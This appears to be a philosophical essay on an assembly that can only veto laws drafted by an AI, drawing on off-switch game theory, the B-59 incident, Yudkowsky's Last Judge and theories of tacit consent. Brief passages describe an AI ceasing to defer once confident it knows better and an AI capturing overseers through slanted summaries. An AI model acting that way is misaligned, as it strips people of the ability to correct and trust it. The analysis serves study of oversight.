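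This defence is strongest where an elected parliament can change a commission's brief or abolish it. The assembly example has no such parliament, so Pettit's case for central banks and electoral commissions doesn't extend to an AI with the sole right to propose laws. Roussin's criticism also applies only partly. She worried about experts correcting laws made by the people's representatives, whereas here citizens correct laws made by an expert system. The arrangement lets ordinary people contest laws, which she would presumably welcome, but it takes away the law-making that she wanted to protect.

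### Republican writing on AI

Much of the republican work on AI concerns systems that already influence people, such as advertising and social media algorithms. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) argues that these algorithms and the companies that develop them can shape what people do and believe, and even influence elections, without being accountable to the people they affect. One example is a person who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because targeted advertisements might spoil the surprise. The algorithm has changed the shopper's behaviour without interfering. Hamilton concludes that people are free only if they have mechanisms to hold algorithms and their developers accountable.

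Protection against domination requires more than a right to refuse what a system produces. Hamilton, borrowing a term from Pettit, uses "antipower" to mean a reciprocal power over the people and institutions that govern one's life. The assembly's 100 citizens have little such power over the AI. When they reject a draft, the AI keeps the same aims and its developers face no consequences.

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram are more hopeful about automated government in "Rule by Automation" (2022). Hamilton reports their argument that algorithms could reduce domination because they have no will of their own, leave less to officials' discretion, and keep mood, hunger and pride from affecting judgment. If an AI has no will, it can't dominate the assembly, however little the citizens can do. Pettit's definition gives this some support, since he holds that an agent can dominate only if it is aware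 of its power.

But whoever chose the AI's aims does have a will, and Sparks and Jayaram recognise the danger. They say that when a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, its officials must be under the "equal influence of citizens", so that customers can challenge decisions and the algorithm does not simply transmit its creators' will. Their argument is also weaker for a system that plans how to get its drafts past the assembly, because it looks much more like an agent than a lending formula does.

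In *The Digital Republic* (2022), Jamie Susskind argues for a larger popular role, in which communities decide democratically what moral standards algorithms must meet. Hamilton objects that those standards may themselves violate some members' liberty. For much the same reason, Pettit wants people to be able to contest decisions as well as help make them. Hamilton's objection therefore supports letting individuals contest the standards, but gives no reason to stop setting them democratically.

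Susskind's proposal thus requires shared control, and Sparks and Jayaram's condition suggests the same. Hamilton's principle may not, since strong editorial institutions might satisfy it, such as courts that could penalise developers or order changes to a system's aims. But these institutions would give citizens far more power than a 30-day window to reject a draft.

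## How a power to refuse insures against irreversible catastrophe

A veto can also work as a kind of insurance. Ordinary insurance pays people after a loss, which is no help if the loss is the end of their civilisation. A power to refuse can prevent such a loss while letting good proposals through. The equivalent of a premium is the benefit people give up when they refuse something good by mistake. This argument applies even to an AI system that dominates nobody, since a well-meaning system can still propose something disastrous.

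### The value of refusing with good judgment

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot is designed to do what is best for the human but is uncertain about what she values. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. The researchers wanted to know when a robot would leave its off switch working. Because the robot's payoff is defined as the human's, their calculation also shows how much the power to refuse is worth to her.

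Let U be the value of the plan to the human, relative to a default worth zero. Without a veto, she gets U even if it is negative. If she knows U and refuses whenever it is negative, she gets the higher of U and zero.

Suppose U follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean m and standard deviation s. We can write U as m + sZ, where Z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The human accepts when Z is above −m/s. This happens with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ gives the share of the standard curve that lies below a point. Accepted plans therefore contribute m times Φ(m/s), plus s times the contribution of Z in those cases, which works out to the height of the standard curve at m/s, written φ(m/s). Refused plans contribute nothing. The expected result is:

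mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s)

If m = 1 and s = 1, a power to refuse raises the expected result from 1 to 1.08. If s = 2, the expected result rises to 1.40, because a less predictable proposer produces more losses for the human to avoid. She can benefit even from a proposer whose plans do harm on average. If m = −1 and s = 2, the power to refuse raises the expected result from −1 to about 0.40.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that serves a perfectly rational human never does worse by letting her decide whether its plan goes ahead, whatever it believes about the plan's value to her. They compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. The benefit arises entirely because she refuses plans that would harm her. If lightning rather than the human sometimes tripped the switch, it would stop good and bad plans alike, and the robot would do at least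 as well by acting on its own best guess.

### The cost of mistakes

Real people do not know U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where showing her a big red off switch would be irresponsible. They also model a more capable human who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. She accepts a plan with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means she makes more mistakes.

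With β = 1, she decides wrongly about 27% of the time when a plan is one unit better or worse than the default, but only about 5% of the time when the difference is three units. If the proposer is predictable (m = 1, s = 1), giving her a veto lowers the expected result from 1 to about 0.87. If the proposer is more erratic (m = 1, s = 2), the veto raises the expected result from 1 to about 1.21, even though her judgment is no more reliable.

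Bell curves describe catastrophes badly, because catastrophes are rare and much larger than ordinary losses. A simpler calculation treats them separately. Let p be the chance that a proposal is catastrophic and L the loss if it is. All other proposals bring a benefit B. The human catches a share c of the catastrophes and mistakenly refuses a share f of the good proposals. On average, her veto saves pcL per proposal and costs (1 − p)fB, so it is worth having if:

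p·c·L > (1 − p)·f·B

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is catastrophic. A catastrophe does 10,000 units of harm (L), a good proposal brings 10 units of benefit (B), and the human refuses 5% of good proposals. Her mistaken refusals lose about 0.5 units of benefit per proposal on average, and her correct refusals prevent 10c units of harm, where c is the fraction of catastrophic proposals she refuses. The veto therefore does more good than harm if she refuses more than about one catastrophic proposal in 20 (c > 0.05).

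This threshold is low because the proposals in the example are worth almost nothing on average. The expected benefit of 9.99 and the expected loss of 10 nearly cancel out, so a person who refused 5% of all proposals at random would break even. A veto that barely meets this threshold also gives very little protection over time. Without a veto, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 proposals is 63%. A veto that catches one catastrophic proposal in 20 lowers that chance to 61%. One that catches nine in ten lowers it to about 10%, but over 10,000 proposals the chance is 63% again. Even one irreversible catastrophe can't be undone, so people who want lasting safety need someone much better at catching catastrophic proposals than this threshold requires.

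The threshold also rises as the proposer becomes safer. If only one proposal in 10,000 is catastrophic, the human has to catch half of the catastrophes. At one in 100,000, even catching all of them would not make up for refusing 5% of good proposals. This is a serious argument for handing decisions to AI, because human refusals would do more harm than good if the system were reliable enough. However, the assembly could not establish such a low risk from a record of a few hundred harmless drafts. The threshold also depends heavily on L, which someone who counts the loss of all future generations will put far above 10,000.

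An AI system could make the same calculation about the humans who check it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot certain of what the human wants will defer to her only if she is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that, when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a very uncertain robot has a strong incentive to defer but becomes too inefficient to be useful. In the assembly example, we assumed that officials always carry out the citizens' rejections. If carrying them out depends on the AI's cooperation, the citizens could lose their insurance when the AI becomes confident that it knows better.

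### Waiting for more information

Refusing can make sense even when a proposal looks good on average. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that irreversible decisions call for extra caution when people expect to learn more later. People can develop a wild valley next year if they leave it alone now, but they may never be able to restore it once it is developed. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice available option value.

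Suppose the AI drafts a law to flood a valley for a reservoir. The project is equally likely to be worth 100 or −80 compared with leaving the valley alone, so its average value is 10. An assembly that had to settle the matter today should accept. But if a year of study would reveal which figure is right, the assembly could refuse now and accept next year only if the project proved to be worth 100. That plan is worth 50 on average, so it would be better even if the delay reduced that value by 10.

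The plan works only if the AI proposes the reservoir again, which the citizens cannot make it do. If they refuse and it never proposes the reservoir again, they get nothing. In this example, refusing is better than accepting as long as the chance of a second proposal is above one in five, ignoring any harm from the delay. A parliament that could write its own reservoir bill would not have to estimate that chance.

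A parliament can try out a parking charge and scrap it if it fails, but citizens who can only refuse new laws cannot undo even a parking charge unless the AI offers to remove it. They therefore have good reason to refuse some laws that a parliament could safely try. To get the same protection against irreversible mistakes, they have to give up more laws that might have worked.

If the AI reliably resubmits good drafts after they are refused, mistaken refusals do less harm, because citizens lose only the benefit they would have had during the delay. If that loss is 1 instead of 10, the veto in the earlier example is worthwhile even when the assembly catches only one catastrophe in 200.

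### The submarine B-59

The most famous refusal credited with preventing a catastrophe took place on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. American ships and aircraft were dropping explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the usual story, recounted by Peace News, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. He needed two other officers to agree before firing it, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. According to The Past, the other three submarines in the group required only two officers to agree, so on this account it was luck that the extra veto holder was aboard B-59.

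Historians disagree about whether Arkhipov had a veto. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, compared two books based on interviews with the submariners. One says only a special order from the defence minister could authorise use of the nuclear torpedoes. The other, which Drent found less credible on this point, says the submarines could use them if the Americans attacked. The National Security Archive (2012) reported that the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedoes if an American attack holed the hull. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly*, the top three officers on B-59 had "made a compact to vote" on firing. If so, Arkhipov's say may have come from an agreement among the officers rather than from naval rules.

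The evidence for the refusal itself is thin. Drent traces the story to Vadim Orlov, a young communications intelligence officer on board. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, gave a different account in a 2012 interview reported by the National Security Archive (2022). He said B-59 had already surfaced when Savitsky mistook aggressive American manoeuvres for an attack, called for a dive and ordered the torpedo prepared. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called him back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

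Arkhipov did not claim to have refused anything in his only known public statement about the incident, a 1997 talk translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. He said that an American plane's searchlights had blinded the people on the bridge, and that when the captain could see again, it became clear that the plane was firing past the submarine. His account is weak evidence against Orlov's story, because he used the talk to defend the navy's reputation and avoided discussing nuclear weapons.

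Both versions may be partly true. In The American Scholar's summary of Plokhy's account, Arkhipov dissuaded Savitsky only long enough for the submarine to surface, and then the danger returned. Plokhy's *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think* attributes the world's escape from nuclear war in 1962 mainly to "sheer luck". The sources give good reason to think that Savitsky came close to using the torpedo and that Arkhipov helped stop him, but much less reason to think that Arkhipov did so by using a formal veto.

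If Orlov was right, the need for one more person's consent may have prevented a nuclear war. This requirement worked because the default, leaving the torpedo in its tube, was safe. If Ketov was right, what Arkhipov saw from the tower and his influence over the captain mattered more than any right to refuse, and the blocked stairway gave him time to act. In the usual story, Arkhipov also did more than the assembly could, because he persuaded Savitsky to surface, which was safer.

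Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that conditions at sea might have more than once led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons. If a safeguard has even a small chance of failing each time people need it, the chance that it fails at least once grows with each use.

### Yudkowsky's Last Judge

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an AI that would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. In case the design went wrong, he suggested that the programmers might appoint a Last Judge with a veto over the whole future. This person, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the outcome the AI had planned and answer only yes or no. If the judge said no, the programmers would shut the AI down.

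Yudkowsky gave the judge no power to edit because he did not want a few people to impose their wishes on everyone else. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. He also saw that repeated refusals could become a way to steer. If the programmers tried three designs and chose the one they liked best, they would have about 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since choosing among three options takes log₂3 bits. He thought three tries acceptable but warned strongly against trying 16.

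Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives another reason for the limit. If a project rejected a dozen designs, the first to pass would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. A veto therefore cannot make up for a proposer that rarely produces anything worth accepting. For example, suppose 900 of every 1,000 designs are catastrophic, and a judge catches 90% of those and mistakenly refuses 5% of the good ones. She will approve 90 catastrophic designs and 95 good ones, so nearly half of the designs she approves will be catastrophic. The same judge would be very reliable if nine in ten designs were good.

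The judge might also refuse a good future because it was strange. Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagined Americans from 1800 looking at the United States in 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Arbital describes a trade-off in which people who check the AI's plan can catch a disastrous error but may also be tempted to override a good plan that offends them. Limiting the judge to one yes-or-no answer prevents her from rewriting the plan to suit herself, but does not improve her judgment.

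A later LessWrong post, *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, argues that working out what the AI should aim for is no less urgent with such a safeguard. The off switch could malfunction, or reckless people could remove it. Even sensible people might disable it if it kept stopping their AI, especially if they suspected a fault and feared that a rival was about to launch something worse. The post also considers using a computed, idealised version of a real person as the judge. It warns that this judge might approve a future that the person would hate, and would not necessarily protect the billions of other people affected.

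The post compares the judge to a seatbelt, which would be dangerous for a driver who thought it protected him against everything. For example, if a judge catches half of all catastrophic plans, but designers who rely on her produce more than twice as many, more catastrophes will get through than with no judge. The post accepts that careful designers might still be better off with one. Its criticism is therefore compatible with keeping the veto, but the designers would still have to do the work of authorship, which is deciding what the AI is for.

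### Harms that refusals do not prevent

Yudkowsky wrote that until the AI was irrevocably running, people could always say no and "humanity will be no worse off than before". But refusing guarantees only what would have happened without the AI, which could itself be a catastrophe. In the same essay, he warned that without a solution some other AI project was likely to destroy the world, and he acknowledged that continuing past three tries might be better than letting humanity perish.

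Suppose a deadly epidemic reaches the country in the assembly example, and the old law gives officials no power to trace infections or buy vaccines. If the AI drafts an emergency law and the assembly mistakenly refuses it, people die as a result. The veto is useless if the AI drafts nothing. The threshold formula can account for the mistaken refusal by giving some good proposals a very large B, but it has no term for a proposal the AI never makes. The off-switch game also leaves out this problem, since its robot always has an action to propose and its human only decides whether to allow it.

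Catastrophes can also build up from steps that are each harmless. For example, ten drafts might each move one essential service, such as water, electricity or hospital records, onto the same computer network. Each move saves money, and the services still on other systems can cover for a failure. After the tenth draft, one fault can stop all ten services. The assembly might assess every draft correctly against the law in force at the time and still end up with an arrangement it would have refused if a single draft had proposed it.

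Citizens who noticed the pattern could stop it, for example by resolving to refuse any draft that put more than five services on one network. A veto can therefore help against gradual harm, but only if its holders consider more than the current draft and act before the damage is done. If they notice only after the eighth draft, they can refuse the ninth but cannot undo the first eight. The off-switch game models this situation poorly because its robot and human interact only once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left repeated decisions for future work, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* still listed them as an open question in 2025.

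Adding more veto holders can catch more catastrophes, but it also blocks more good proposals. Suppose each holder independently catches half of all catastrophes and mistakenly refuses 5% of good proposals, and any one of them can stop a proposal. With the figures used earlier (p = 0.001, L = 10,000 and B = 10), the results are:

| Veto holders | Catastrophes caught | Good proposals accepted | Average gain per proposal over having no veto |
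|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 94% | 81% | 7.5 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 60% | 6.0 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.6% | 0.1 |

Four veto holders give the best result in this example. If each of the 100 citizens had a personal veto, they would stop nearly every catastrophe, but fewer than one good law in 100 would pass. In practice, the best number of holders would usually be lower. People who read the same misleading explanation tend to miss the same danger, so each extra holder catches less than the table shows. The assembly holds its veto as a body, so one member's mistake does not block a good law.

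### Who should hold the veto

The insurance argument implies that whoever would use the veto best should hold it. Suppose the assembly catches half of all catastrophic drafts and refuses 5% of good ones, while a second AI system catches 95% and refuses 1%. On the earlier figures, the assembly's veto is worth about 4.5 per draft and the second system's about 9.4. If only one of them can hold the veto, the argument favours taking it from the citizens and giving it to the second system. Yudkowsky similarly advised programmers never to act without giving "some humane higher intelligence a veto".

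There are good reasons for humans to hold the power to refuse for now. They know things about their own lives and values that an AI may have misunderstood, which is why the robot in the off-switch game learns from the human's decision. They are also less likely to share an AI's blind spots than a second AI with similar training. But these reasons depend on people being good at refusing, and people would be a less valuable check if they habitually approved whatever they received.

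The argument holds even if people have no role in making decisions and someone else holds the veto that protects them. A ten-year-old who has inherited a house, for example, may have a guardian who decides whether to propose a sale and a judge who must approve it. If the judge is careful, the girl is as safe from a ruinous sale as if she held the veto herself and used it equally well. The assembly's citizens may be just as safe from a ruinous law, but this doesn't show that they govern themselves, because the girl has the same kind of protection and does not govern herself.

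## Whether leaving a veto unused counts as consent

The girl whose guardian and judge look after her house can't consent to its sale, because she is ten. The 100 citizens in the assembly example are adults, so a defender of the arrangement can argue that they agree to a draft law if they have 30 days to stop it and don't. If so, their veto protects them and also means that they have authorised each new law.

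Philosophers call this tacit consent, which people give by silence or inaction when they could have objected. They have mostly used the idea to explain why people who never promised to obey a government might still have a duty to obey it.

### Residents, passengers and silent peoples

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) holds that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can subject them to a government. Most people have never expressly agreed to obey one. In section 119, Locke argues that anyone who has possessions in a country, or enjoys any part of it, tacitly consents to its laws. His examples include owning land, lodging somewhere for a week and travelling on the highway.

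Locke thought tacit consent obliges people to obey a government's laws only while they enjoy some part of its territory. Living quietly under those laws doesn't make them members of the society, which requires an express promise. Locke compared the tacit consenter to someone who stays for a while with another man's family and follows the rules of the house. So even if the citizens' silence amounted to tacit consent in his sense, it would show only that they must obey the laws, not that they belong to the body that decides them.

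Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that a poor peasant has no free choice to leave his country if he speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on small wages. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man who was carried onto a ship asleep consents to the master's authority by staying aboard, when he would drown if he left. He thought people could give implied consent only if they believed the matter depended on their choice. In the Revolution of 1688, he wrote, a majority of seven hundred people settled the succession for nearly ten million. He didn't doubt that most of the ten million accepted the result willingly, but they had not been given the choice.

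The assembly's members are better off than Hume's peasant, because they can vote against a draft without emigrating. But they can't refuse the arrangement under which the AI writes every draft. They are like the man on the ship if he could reject any change of course. His silence about a new course might count as consent to it, but he still woke up on board and has never agreed that the master should be in command.

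Defenders of refusal can find more support in Rousseau's *Social Contract* (1762), though he is better known for insisting that the people must ratify every law in person. He allowed that rulers' commands can pass for the general will, which aims at the common good, if the people are free to oppose them and do not. Then, he wrote, "universal silence is taken to imply the consent of the people". This standard is demanding, because silence is not universal if 40 members vote against a draft that still passes. The assembly's silence also cannot stand for the people's if nobody outside the assembly can object.

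People also keep quiet for reasons other than agreement. In Review of Democracy's *Listening for Silences* (2023), the political theorist Michael Freeden says that silence can signal tacit consent, holding back or simmering resentment. Treating an unused veto as consent therefore requires a way to tell these apart.

### Simmons's conditions

The philosopher A. John Simmons proposed a test for consent in a 1976 article and repeated it in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). By his definition, a person consents when she knowingly, intentionally and voluntarily gives someone else a special right to act where normally only she is free to act, and takes on a duty not to interfere. She can do this by saying nothing. In his example, a company chairman tells his board that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. By staying silent,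 the members give him the right to move the meeting and become obliged to attend on Tuesday.

Simmons set five conditions for silence to count as consent. One is that the situation clearly calls for consent and the person is aware of this, which rules out a board member who has fallen asleep. The assembly's members know that their job is to accept or refuse, but they also need to know about each draft. If the AI publishes 60 drafts in a day and a member leaves one unopened, her silence on that draft fails the condition, as the sleeping board member's does.

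People must also know how to object and have a definite and reasonable period in which to do it. Thirty days is definite, and it is plenty of time to consider a parking charge but probably too little for a 2,000-page tax code. The assembly's silence could therefore count as consent to the charge but not to the tax code.

The condition that the arrangement meets best is that people know when the time for objecting will end, since everyone knows it ends on the thirtieth day. But the deadline matters more here than in the boardroom, because the citizens cannot reopen a law, while the board can discuss its timetable again next month.

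Objecting must also be reasonably easy for silence to count as consent. Simmons imagines a board whose traditions require dissenters to turn a perfect back handspring. Voting no in the assembly is much easier, but it stops a draft only if enough other members do the same. A member who votes no and loses has made her dissent clear, so the others' silence cannot count as her consent.

Simmons's last condition is that objecting must not have extremely harmful consequences. The board's silence would not be consent if the chairman would dismiss and imprison anyone who objected, but it still could be if members only feared losing a lift to the station. Nobody punishes the assembly's members for voting no, but the default may be terrible. In the epidemic described earlier, for example, they might let an emergency law pass only because people would die under the old one.

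Taken literally, Simmons's condition implies that the assembly's silence is not consent when refusing would be disastrous. A patient can agree to an operation because she would die without it, but a surgeon normally asks her to say yes and doesn't treat her silence as permission. Simmons likewise lets silence count as consent even when his conditions aren't met, if the person confirms that she means it that way. So when refusing would be disastrous, the assembly should vote expressly for a draft if it wants its agreement to count. Even an express vote would be suspect if the AI had caused the emergency by leaving a failing law in place for years.

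A veto still meets these conditions better than residence does. Simmons considered a state that formally asks its adults to stay or leave, as Socrates said Athens did. Such a state could easily make the choice and the deadline clear, but people who left might lose their home, family and friends, whereas members who refuse a draft don't risk losing these. Simmons concluded that very few people have tacitly consented to their governments, because governments rarely present them with a suitable choice. The assembly's members get such a choice with every draft, which gives them an advantage over most citizens today.

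But only 100 people get the veto. Everyone else in the country has no way to object, so on Simmons's test their silence isn't consent. Locke would answer that people who unite to form a community agree to let the majority decide for them. Simmons pointed out that this conflicts with the idea that made consent theories attractive, that only a person's own consent can bind her. On his more generous reading of these theories, majority rule binds only the people who originally agreed to it. Residents who had voted to set up the assembly might therefore have consented to its decisions, but their grandchildren would not have.

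Simmons also distinguished consent, which is an act, from approval, which is an attitude. A poll might find that 90% of the country likes the AI's laws, but this would not show that anyone had given the AI the right to make them. People can also consent to things they don't approve of. The teaching notes *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* give the example of someone who consents because she would be embarrassed to be the only dissenter.

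Other philosophers have offered less demanding accounts. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent and argues that it can be a key part of a theory of legitimacy. Joseph Raz thought people could consent without aiming to take on an obligation. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* gives his example of visitors who have read that everyone entering a park must follow certain rules, but who go in only to enjoy themselves. For Raz, people consent by an act or omission if they believe that it will change someone's rights or duties, that it will do so because they have this belief, and that observers will understand this. A member who lets a draft pass so that she can go home early could meet this definition, but only if she knows about the draft.

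In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Davis (2017) treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can rebut. This view would suit the assembly well, because an unopposed draft would count as agreed until someone showed otherwise. Someone could rebut the presumption by showing that nobody had read the draft.

### A million decisions a day

An assembly might read every new law, but an AI that governed a country would also have to apply the laws, for example by deciding benefit claims and building permits. Suppose it makes a million such decisions a day, and the 100 citizens can veto any of them. If each citizen spends five minutes on a case and works for eight hours without a break, she can examine 96 cases. Together they can examine 9,600, or 0.96% of the total, leaving 990,400 that nobody looks at. Examining every case at that pace would take more than 10,400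 reviewers. For the 100 citizens to examine them all, they would have to spend less than three seconds on each.

On both Simmons's account and Raz's, the citizens do not consent to a decision they know nothing about merely by failing to veto it. A defender of the arrangement could reply that the citizens don't have to consent to each decision separately. One of Simmons's examples is consenting to let a friend handle one's financial affairs, which doesn't require reading every bank transfer. Similarly, the assembly could accept a policy of paying housing benefit to every household below a certain income, and thereby consent to thousands of payments that its members never see.

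A policy of accepting whatever the AI decides is harder to defend. Rousseau thought a people could say that it now wills what a certain man wills, but not "What he wills tomorrow, I too shall will". He believed a people that simply promised to obey would cease to be a people. Simmons is more permissive, since he thinks a person can consent to be governed by a majority's decisions without knowing what those decisions will be.

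Even if Simmons is right, open-ended consent gives reviewers little to check. They can compare a payment with the income limit in the housing policy, but they can't show that a decision goes beyond a promise to accept every decision. The citizens also can't withdraw their consent after the 30 days, whereas someone whose friend manages her money can usually end the arrangement.

If the assembly has consented to a specific policy, its members can use their 9,600 reviews to test whether the AI is following it. Suppose they choose cases at random and can recognise a breach in five minutes. If 1% of all decisions breach the policy, they will find about 96 breaches, which is good evidence that something is wrong. But if only 100 of the million decisions breach it, there is about a 38% chance that the reviewers will find none of them. On average they will find about one, and the other 99 will go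 uncorrected.

People who receive a decision could do some of this work themselves, because they already know their own cases. If one person in 200 objected, the reviewers would have 5,000 cases a day, which they could handle. Relying on objections would miss errors that nobody has a reason to report, such as overpayments. It would also give everyone a right to object, which only 100 people have in the assembly example.

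### Why a veto goes unused

Suppose two countries have assemblies like this one, and neither has rejected a draft in five years. In one country, members read the drafts, listen to critics and compare the AI's past predictions with what happened. They reject nothing because they are satisfied. In the other, members rely on summaries in which the AI leaves out the costs of its proposals, and they review only cases it has picked. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) calls it trust when people who could still refuse make an informed choice not to, and capture when the AI has degraded their information, options or ability to coordinate.

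The approval rate is 100% in both countries, so it can't show which assembly has consented. The difference matters because, according to Simmons, people must consent knowingly. If the AI describes a rent increase as a rent freeze, members who let the draft pass have agreed to a freeze and not to the increase.

One way to tell the two situations apart is to test whether the members notice bad drafts. With their agreement, an independent group could occasionally give them a draft with a serious flaw. If they caught most of these flaws, their silence about real drafts would be better evidence that they were satisfied.

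Some cases will remain unclear. Even an honest summary leaves most things out, and a reviewer with five minutes for each case has to depend on the AI's choice of what to include. It is reasonable to ask whether she would still rely on the summaries if she knew how the AI made that choice.

A veto can also fall out of use through habit. Hume wrote that obedience becomes so familiar that most people never ask where it came from. Over time, a nation willingly accepts a family of rulers it had regarded as usurpers, because people think long possession, rather than their own consent, has given the family a right to rule. People who grew up under the AI's laws might feel the same way. If they no longer believed that the laws depended on their choice, their silence would not be consent by Hume's standard, even if nobody had deceived them and they were perfectly content.

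### Good government and the right to rule

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, argues that dismissing the question of consent because a state benefits people confuses two ways of evaluating it. To justify the state is to show that some type of state is morally acceptable and better than having no state. Legitimacy is a particular state's right to rule particular people. Simmons takes from Locke the view that a state has this right only if its subjects have freely consented to its power, and only while it stays within the terms of their consent. On this view, the AI would not gain the right to rule people just because its laws made them healthier, safer and better housed.

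He illustrates the distinction with Robert Nozick's theory of the minimal state, which protects everyone in its territory and does not redistribute property. Nozick argued that such a state could be justified. But if someone imposed one on a people entirely by force, it would have no more right to enforce justice than any group of its subjects. Similarly, the benefits of the AI's laws may show that this is a good way to run a country without showing that the AI, or whoever installed it, has a right to run this one. A financial adviser who secretly took over a stranger's savings and doubled them would have done him a favour, but she would have no right to touch the money.

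Simmons acknowledges that his view is a minority one. He says philosophers today typically think that the same arguments show a state to be both justified and legitimate. On that view, an AI that governed justly enough might not need anyone's actual consent. If legitimacy does require actual consent, and very few people have consented to their governments, then most existing states are not legitimate either. A defender of the veto-only arrangement could say that it is at least no worse than those states, and that some of its citizens are asked about each new law.

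Still, there are good reasons to keep the two questions separate. According to a contribution to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Huemer's Problem of Political Authority*, justice concerns the content of individual laws, while legitimacy concerns the standing of the institution that issues them. People who conflate the two may overlook that a state's right to rule doesn't grow in proportion to the justice of its laws, and may forget to judge each law on its merits. The AI could draft an unjust law even if every citizen had agreed to let it draft the laws.

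On Simmons's view, the AI would have a right to rule only if the citizens consented to the arrangement itself as well as to individual drafts. A vote at the beginning would not be enough, since Locke held that parents cannot bind their children by any agreement. If the arrangement expired every ten years unless the citizens expressly renewed it, they would still have only a power to refuse, but refusing would let them end the AI's monopoly on proposals rather than just keep an old law in force. If they also had a tolerable alternative and understood what they were renewing, their consent would be much more convincing than 30 days of silence about a draft.

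Citizens who renewed the arrangement would then resemble a passenger who had bought a ticket more than the man who woke up at sea. But passengers usually choose a ship that is going where they want to go, while these citizens would be agreeing to let the AI choose the destination.

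## The argument that citizens must originate their own laws

Consent can explain why people should obey laws that someone else has made. A more demanding ideal, which philosophers call self-legislation, holds that free people obey only laws they have made themselves. The 100 citizens in the assembly example seem to fall short of this ideal because an AI system writes every new law. But the ideal's best-known defenders disagree about what counts as making a law, and some of them do not require citizens to write anything.

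Rousseau made the classic version of this argument. In *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, Hatch (2024) describes the problem Rousseau set out to solve. People depend on one another's cooperation, which seems to subject each of them to other people's wills. Rousseau thought each person could enjoy the benefits of society and still "obey only himself" if the general will ruled everyone. A citizen shares in that will, so when she obeys a law that expresses it, she is following a decision of her own.

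### Rousseau's lawgiver

Rousseau nevertheless assigned the drafting of a people's first laws to someone who would not rule them. He begins his chapter on this figure, *The Legislator*, by imagining a superior intelligence that understands every human passion without feeling any. Its happiness does not depend on ours, but it is willing to work for ours. People who hope for a wise and impartial drafting AI imagine something similar. Rousseau thought only gods would fit this description, so a people would have to rely on a human genius. He noted that most Greek towns had entrusted their laws to foreigners.

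Rousseau's lawgiver has no right to enact laws. Rousseau reasoned that only the general will can bind citizens, and that nobody can be sure one person's will agrees with it until the people have voted freely. He thought the people could not give up their right to enact laws even if they wanted to. His example is the decemvirs, ten men who wrote laws for Rome in the fifth century BC. They told the Romans that no proposal could pass without their consent, and urged them to author the laws themselves. On this view, people can become a text's authors by approving it, even if someone else wrote it.

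The Roman historian Livy gave the people a larger part in this episode. In his account, the decemvirs displayed the laws, asked citizens to discuss them and point out anything excessive or missing, and corrected the text before the vote. They wanted it to seem that the Romans had proposed the laws as well as approved them. Rousseau mentions the vote but not the corrections, and the assembly's citizens cannot correct the laws they vote on.

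Rousseau's lawgiver also has a temporary job, which is to set up the republic, and he has no place in its constitution afterwards. Rousseau thought that anyone who commands the laws should not command people too, because his laws would then serve his own passions. Lycurgus gave up his throne before he gave Sparta its laws, whereas Rome came close to destruction when it put both powers in the same hands. The AI in the assembly example never leaves, and if it also decides benefit claims and building permits, it has both powers Rousseau wanted to keep apart.

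The chapter also raises a difficulty for the view that approval is enough. Rousseau believed that ordinary people could not follow a lawgiver's reasoning, because good laws impose immediate sacrifices for distant benefits. Lawgivers therefore had to attribute their own wisdom to the gods, "persuading without convincing". Citizens who approve a tax code because the AI has usually been right are in much the same position, since nobody forces their vote but they have not judged the law on its merits.

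### Who may propose

Founding a state is unusual, so the example of the lawgiver does not show who should propose ordinary laws. In dedicating his *Discourse on Inequality* (1754) to his native Geneva, Rousseau wrote that he would have chosen to be born in a country where all citizens held the right of legislation but only magistrates could propose new laws. The citizens would be content with "sanctioning" their laws. He blamed dangerous innovations for the ruin of Athens, and wanted laws to change so slowly that people would revere them for their age. He also told the Genevans that they had no master except the wise laws "you have yourselves made".

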